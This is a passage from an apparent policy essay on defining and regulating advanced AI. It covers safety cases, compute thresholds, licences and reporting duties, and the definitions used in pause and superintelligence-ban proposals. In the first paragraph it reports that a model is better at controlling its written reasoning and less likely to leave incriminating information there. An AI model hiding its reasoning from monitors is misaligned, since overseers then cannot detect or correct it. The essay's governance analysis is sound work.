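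Another reply is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The test is then whether the developer has shown that the model won't do harm in the conditions of its release, rather than whether it could. Uncertainty counts against the developer, who knows the system best. But the argument may rest on a safeguard that is becoming less reliable. For example, OpenAI relies partly on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out before they act, and it reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

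The most developed reply combines compute with capability tests. Heim and Koessler, for example, propose using compute as an initial filter. In Toh and Jain's scheme, compute sets a minimum level of control, which tests of dangerous abilities can raise. Toh and Jain also consider how independently the system acts, which field it works in and what it is for. The highest level indicated by any of these factors applies, so low compute alone doesn't exempt a model from stricter control.

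Filtering models by compute before testing them matters because dangerous models are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models a year and five are dangerous. A test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Testing every model would flag about 54, of which only four or five are dangerous. If a compute filter first cuts the number to 30, including four of the five dangerous models, the test flags about five, and nearly three-quarters of those are dangerous. However, the filter leaves dangerous small models untested, and this problem grows as algorithms improve.

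### A ban, a licence or a duty to report

Present tests fall well short of supporting a criminal ban on training or possessing a model with a given ability. A developer doesn't know for certain what a model can do until it has trained it, so the offence could be committed before anyone knew. Whether a model crossed the threshold might also depend on how an expert scored a refusal. Such a ban would also discourage testing. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them, and if possessing such a model were a crime, the announcement would have incriminated the company. Prosecutors would do better with acts that are easy to prove, such as releasing a large model untested, falsifying results or ignoring an order to withdraw.

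A licence is more defensible, depending on what the applicant has to show. No test today could prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a regulator that demanded such proof would have to refuse every advanced model or accept weak evidence. A regulator could reasonably require a licence once a large model had demonstrably done something dangerous, then grant or refuse it based on the strength of the safeguards. Cybersecurity is the best place to start, because an independent laboratory can reproduce Astra's working exploits. In biology, a licence requirement would for now be largely precautionary, much as Europe's rules for edited plants were, and the legislature should say so.

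A duty to test and report depends much less on settled science. A company can report all three of METR's figures, along with how it handled cheating, without anyone deciding which is right. Those reports would also give regulators the evidence they lack to set a licence threshold. But reporting doesn't stop a release, and Astra was on the market two days after OpenAI announced it was Critical.

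## How do proposals to ban or pause advanced AI define it?

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop companies from training the most advanced AI, at least for a time. Together, their proposals use most of the kinds of definition that drafters used for cloning, crops and weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a lasting ban. Two 2025 papers explain how governments could enforce a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al.) describes a "pause button" that would cut off the chips needed for large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,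 Abecassis et al.) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter Pacing the Frontier. Willison quotes its central request on his weblog. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill's terms in the table come from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

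| Proposal | What it targets | Kind of definition | Later models it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | comparison with one model | nearly all leading models, then many ordinary ones |
| Pause button, 2025 | training runs above a ceiling, with 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting figure | proxy | the largest, but not some efficient ones |
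| Statement, October 2025 | "superintelligence" | outcome | none known |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | AI able to destroy humanity, and any unauthorised run above 10²⁴ operations | outcome plus proxy | probably nearly all leading models |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | "the frontier of automated AI development" | method | unclear, since it concerns how companies work |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | a ban on superintelligence, and a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | outcome plus proxy | under the pause, any above the line; under the ban, disputable |

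### More powerful than GPT-4

OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in the month the 2023 letter came out, so the proposed pause applied to whatever a few leading companies trained next. Critics complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers considered total training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. The same page also described the target as models "larger than GPT-4".

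In 2023 larger models were generally more powerful, but by August 2025 "larger" and "more powerful" no longer covered the same models. DeepSeek had trained V3 with roughly a sixth of the computation that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, yet Scher and colleagues place V3 near the state of the art that month. A pause on more powerful systems would have stopped DeepSeek from training V3, while a pause on larger ones would have allowed it.

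The test of power had a different problem. It covered more and more ordinary work as companies well behind the leaders passed GPT-4, some of them publishing their models for anyone to download. This matters little for a request meant to last six months. The institute had not asked anyone to withdraw GPT-4, so the model marked the limit of what people had experience with in March 2023 rather than a known level of danger.

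PauseAI, a campaign group, was still using GPT-4 as a point of comparison in 2024. Its proposal that year combined a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a count of the model's parameters and with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). PauseAI conceded that capabilities are hard to predict and that the capability criterion might be hard to enforce.

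### Compute ceilings as bans

MIRI's draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence by outcome, as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this before training.

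The MIRI draft treaty therefore says that any unauthorised run over its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company can contest the EU's presumption about large models by showing that its model is harmless. The MIRI draft mentions no such defence, although its technical body may exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine.

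The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. The draft combines an outcome, a proxy, forbidden techniques and a list of permitted ones, each to cover a weakness in the others.

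By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would leave these in use, because many are public and nobody could recall the copies, but would forbid training them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues accept that their limit is below what companies already use. They compare their proposal with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap existing warships, and argue that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

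They admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. But they also worry that a treaty covering only machine learning, the family of methods behind current models, might encourage researchers to invent something outside it. Scotts similarly chose ingredients that kept its grass outside the American plant-pest rule.

Proposals differ widely on how much computation to allow in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which would ban training above a ceiling. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been illegal under the two lower ceilings and would have needed a licence under the other two proposals. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would have allowed DeepSeek's V3 and R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B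 (about 5 × 10²⁴). MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would have banned all three.

All of these ceilings are easy to check in advance, at least when the developer cooperates, but the numbers need constant revision.

### Who would change the number?

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable systems each year, so most drafts include a way to update it. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence adjust its ceiling every year. A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support compute thresholds as a filter, have suggested reviews as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a ceiling can be out of date by a factor of three just before an annual review,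 but by a factor of only 1.2 with reviews every two months.

Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change the ceiling at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This allows a fast response, but either government could restore the old, higher ceiling by refusing to agree. Relying on states to meet and agree has risks. Members of the convention on environmental warfare, for example, have not held a review conference since 1992.

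Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the compute ceiling using tests of general ability. Suppose the best model scores 80 on a set of tests after 10²⁵ operations, and a year later another developer reaches 80 with 4 × 10²⁴. The panel would lower the ceiling to about that figure, or further to allow for errors in the tests. They don't want tests for dangerous abilities to trigger the pause itself, because such tests can't reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Their method requires developers to disclose how much compute they used, which OpenAI, for one, does not do. It also lowers the ceiling only after somebody has trained the more efficient model.

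### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

If the limit on training compute keeps falling, it will eventually apply to computers that ordinary people own. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, without monitoring. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so monitoring would rarely affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

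They also estimate that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the smallest cluster needing surveillance would shrink to a third of its size each year. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. At Barnett's highest estimate of progress, sixtyfold a year, it would take about eight months. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

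They propose restricting research so that the limit does not have to fall so far. One invention can undo years of limits, since the transformer, the design behind most language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

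A low ceiling is also harder to enforce against anyone who hides their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They warn that the 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better.

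Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, the container could exceed the treaty's 10²⁴ ceiling in about four months. It would need about 320 years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷, which would take 100,000 chips four months. A government that chose the higher ceiling could be fairly confident of spotting violators, but it would allow runs a thousand times larger. MIRI chose the lower ceiling, so enforcing its treaty would require finding much smaller sites.

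### Naming the method: automated AI research

Pacing the Frontier instead names a way of building AI. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They worry that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and that progress will become too fast to control.

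The phrase would need much refinement to serve as a legal definition. A programmer who accepts a few lines of code from a chatbot has partly automated AI development, and so has a company whose models design and run experiments overnight. The phrase would cover a small firm that let software tune its spam filter, but not a dangerous model that people built by hand with enough chips. Outsiders could not tell from a released model how much of the research a machine had done, so inspectors would need access to the company's records.

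Barnett addresses the same concern by defining systems by outcome. His category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems includes any that could substantially help build a directly harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. This covers more methods, but a regulator would have to judge a model by what its successors might be. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which a model can reach by speeding up progress fivefold, is easier to measure, but by the time a company had measured the speedup over several months, it would already have happened.

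None of this is a serious fault in the letter, which asked for tools and did not propose a rule.

### The dispute over "superintelligence"

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which a note above the statement describes as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build such systems safely and keep control of them, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no threshold and names no regulator.

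The argument for a broad word is that it wins agreement and experts can settle the details later. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right among them, and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Details did follow a month after the statement, when Scher and colleagues published their treaty as an example of what such a ban could look like. But nobody has asked the signatories whether they support inspecting computer rooms or restricting research. Americans agreed that they disliked cloning, but they divided over embryo research once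 Congress had to write a definition.

Critics object that nobody could enforce a ban on "superintelligence". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of tasks becomes unacceptable. The meaning of "development" is also uncertain. A ban on finishing a superintelligence would stop nobody until it was too late, while a ban on working towards one might already cover every company that has announced superintelligence as its goal.

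The Standard reports that the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale surpass the average adult in most academic subjects. A defence lawyer would reply that "human" means the best human, and that most fields of work are not academic subjects. Some people who recklessly break the law could face 20 years in prison, so an American court would probably require it to say much more clearly what it bans.

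The bill would also restrict systems that show dangerous abilities associated with superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This rule would let officials act earlier, but it would depend on tests that are still weak for most abilities.

The pause would be much easier to apply. Until the new department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations. This rule is clear, but on The Standard's account it sets no minimum size for a modification. A hospital that adapted a large public model with a day of extra training might break the law, whereas MIRI's treaty would allow that training without permission. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.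 Sanders intends to revive it in January.

Governments have used the word "superintelligence" without having to define it for a court. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, the signatories can leave the term vague without risking criminal penalties.

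The term has been more awkward in diplomacy. Four days earlier, Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Both sides had agreed to the term, according to the American account covered in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A treaty that depends on a shared definition is unlikely soon if the two governments do not share a name for the subject.

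### Where the comparison with cloning fails

The conditions for lifting a ban in the 2025 statement on superintelligence are much the same as those Kwok and colleagues proposed for cloning.

The result that a ban aims to prevent is much easier to define for cloning than for superintelligence. Opponents of cloning could say in one sentence that they wanted to prevent the creation of a child genetically identical to somebody else. Lawyers argued about mitochondria and delayed twins, but a laboratory could compare the child's DNA with the donor's. There is no comparable test for superintelligence, and people who accept MIRI's definition would not want to run one.

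The consequences of acting late also differ between cloning and AI. Montana could prosecute a clinic after the first cloned birth and deter the next one. Scher and colleagues write that superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so in their view a law that can be enforced only after superintelligence exists would be useless.

Cloning also requires a step that is not part of ordinary IVF, such as moving a skin cell's nucleus into an egg. An inspector who saw a technician do this would recognize it. A company approaching superintelligence might use the same methods it used for last year's chatbot, with more chips or a better algorithm. Draft AI treaties therefore have no distinctive act to forbid, and instead set a threshold on a scale that every developer is already moving along.
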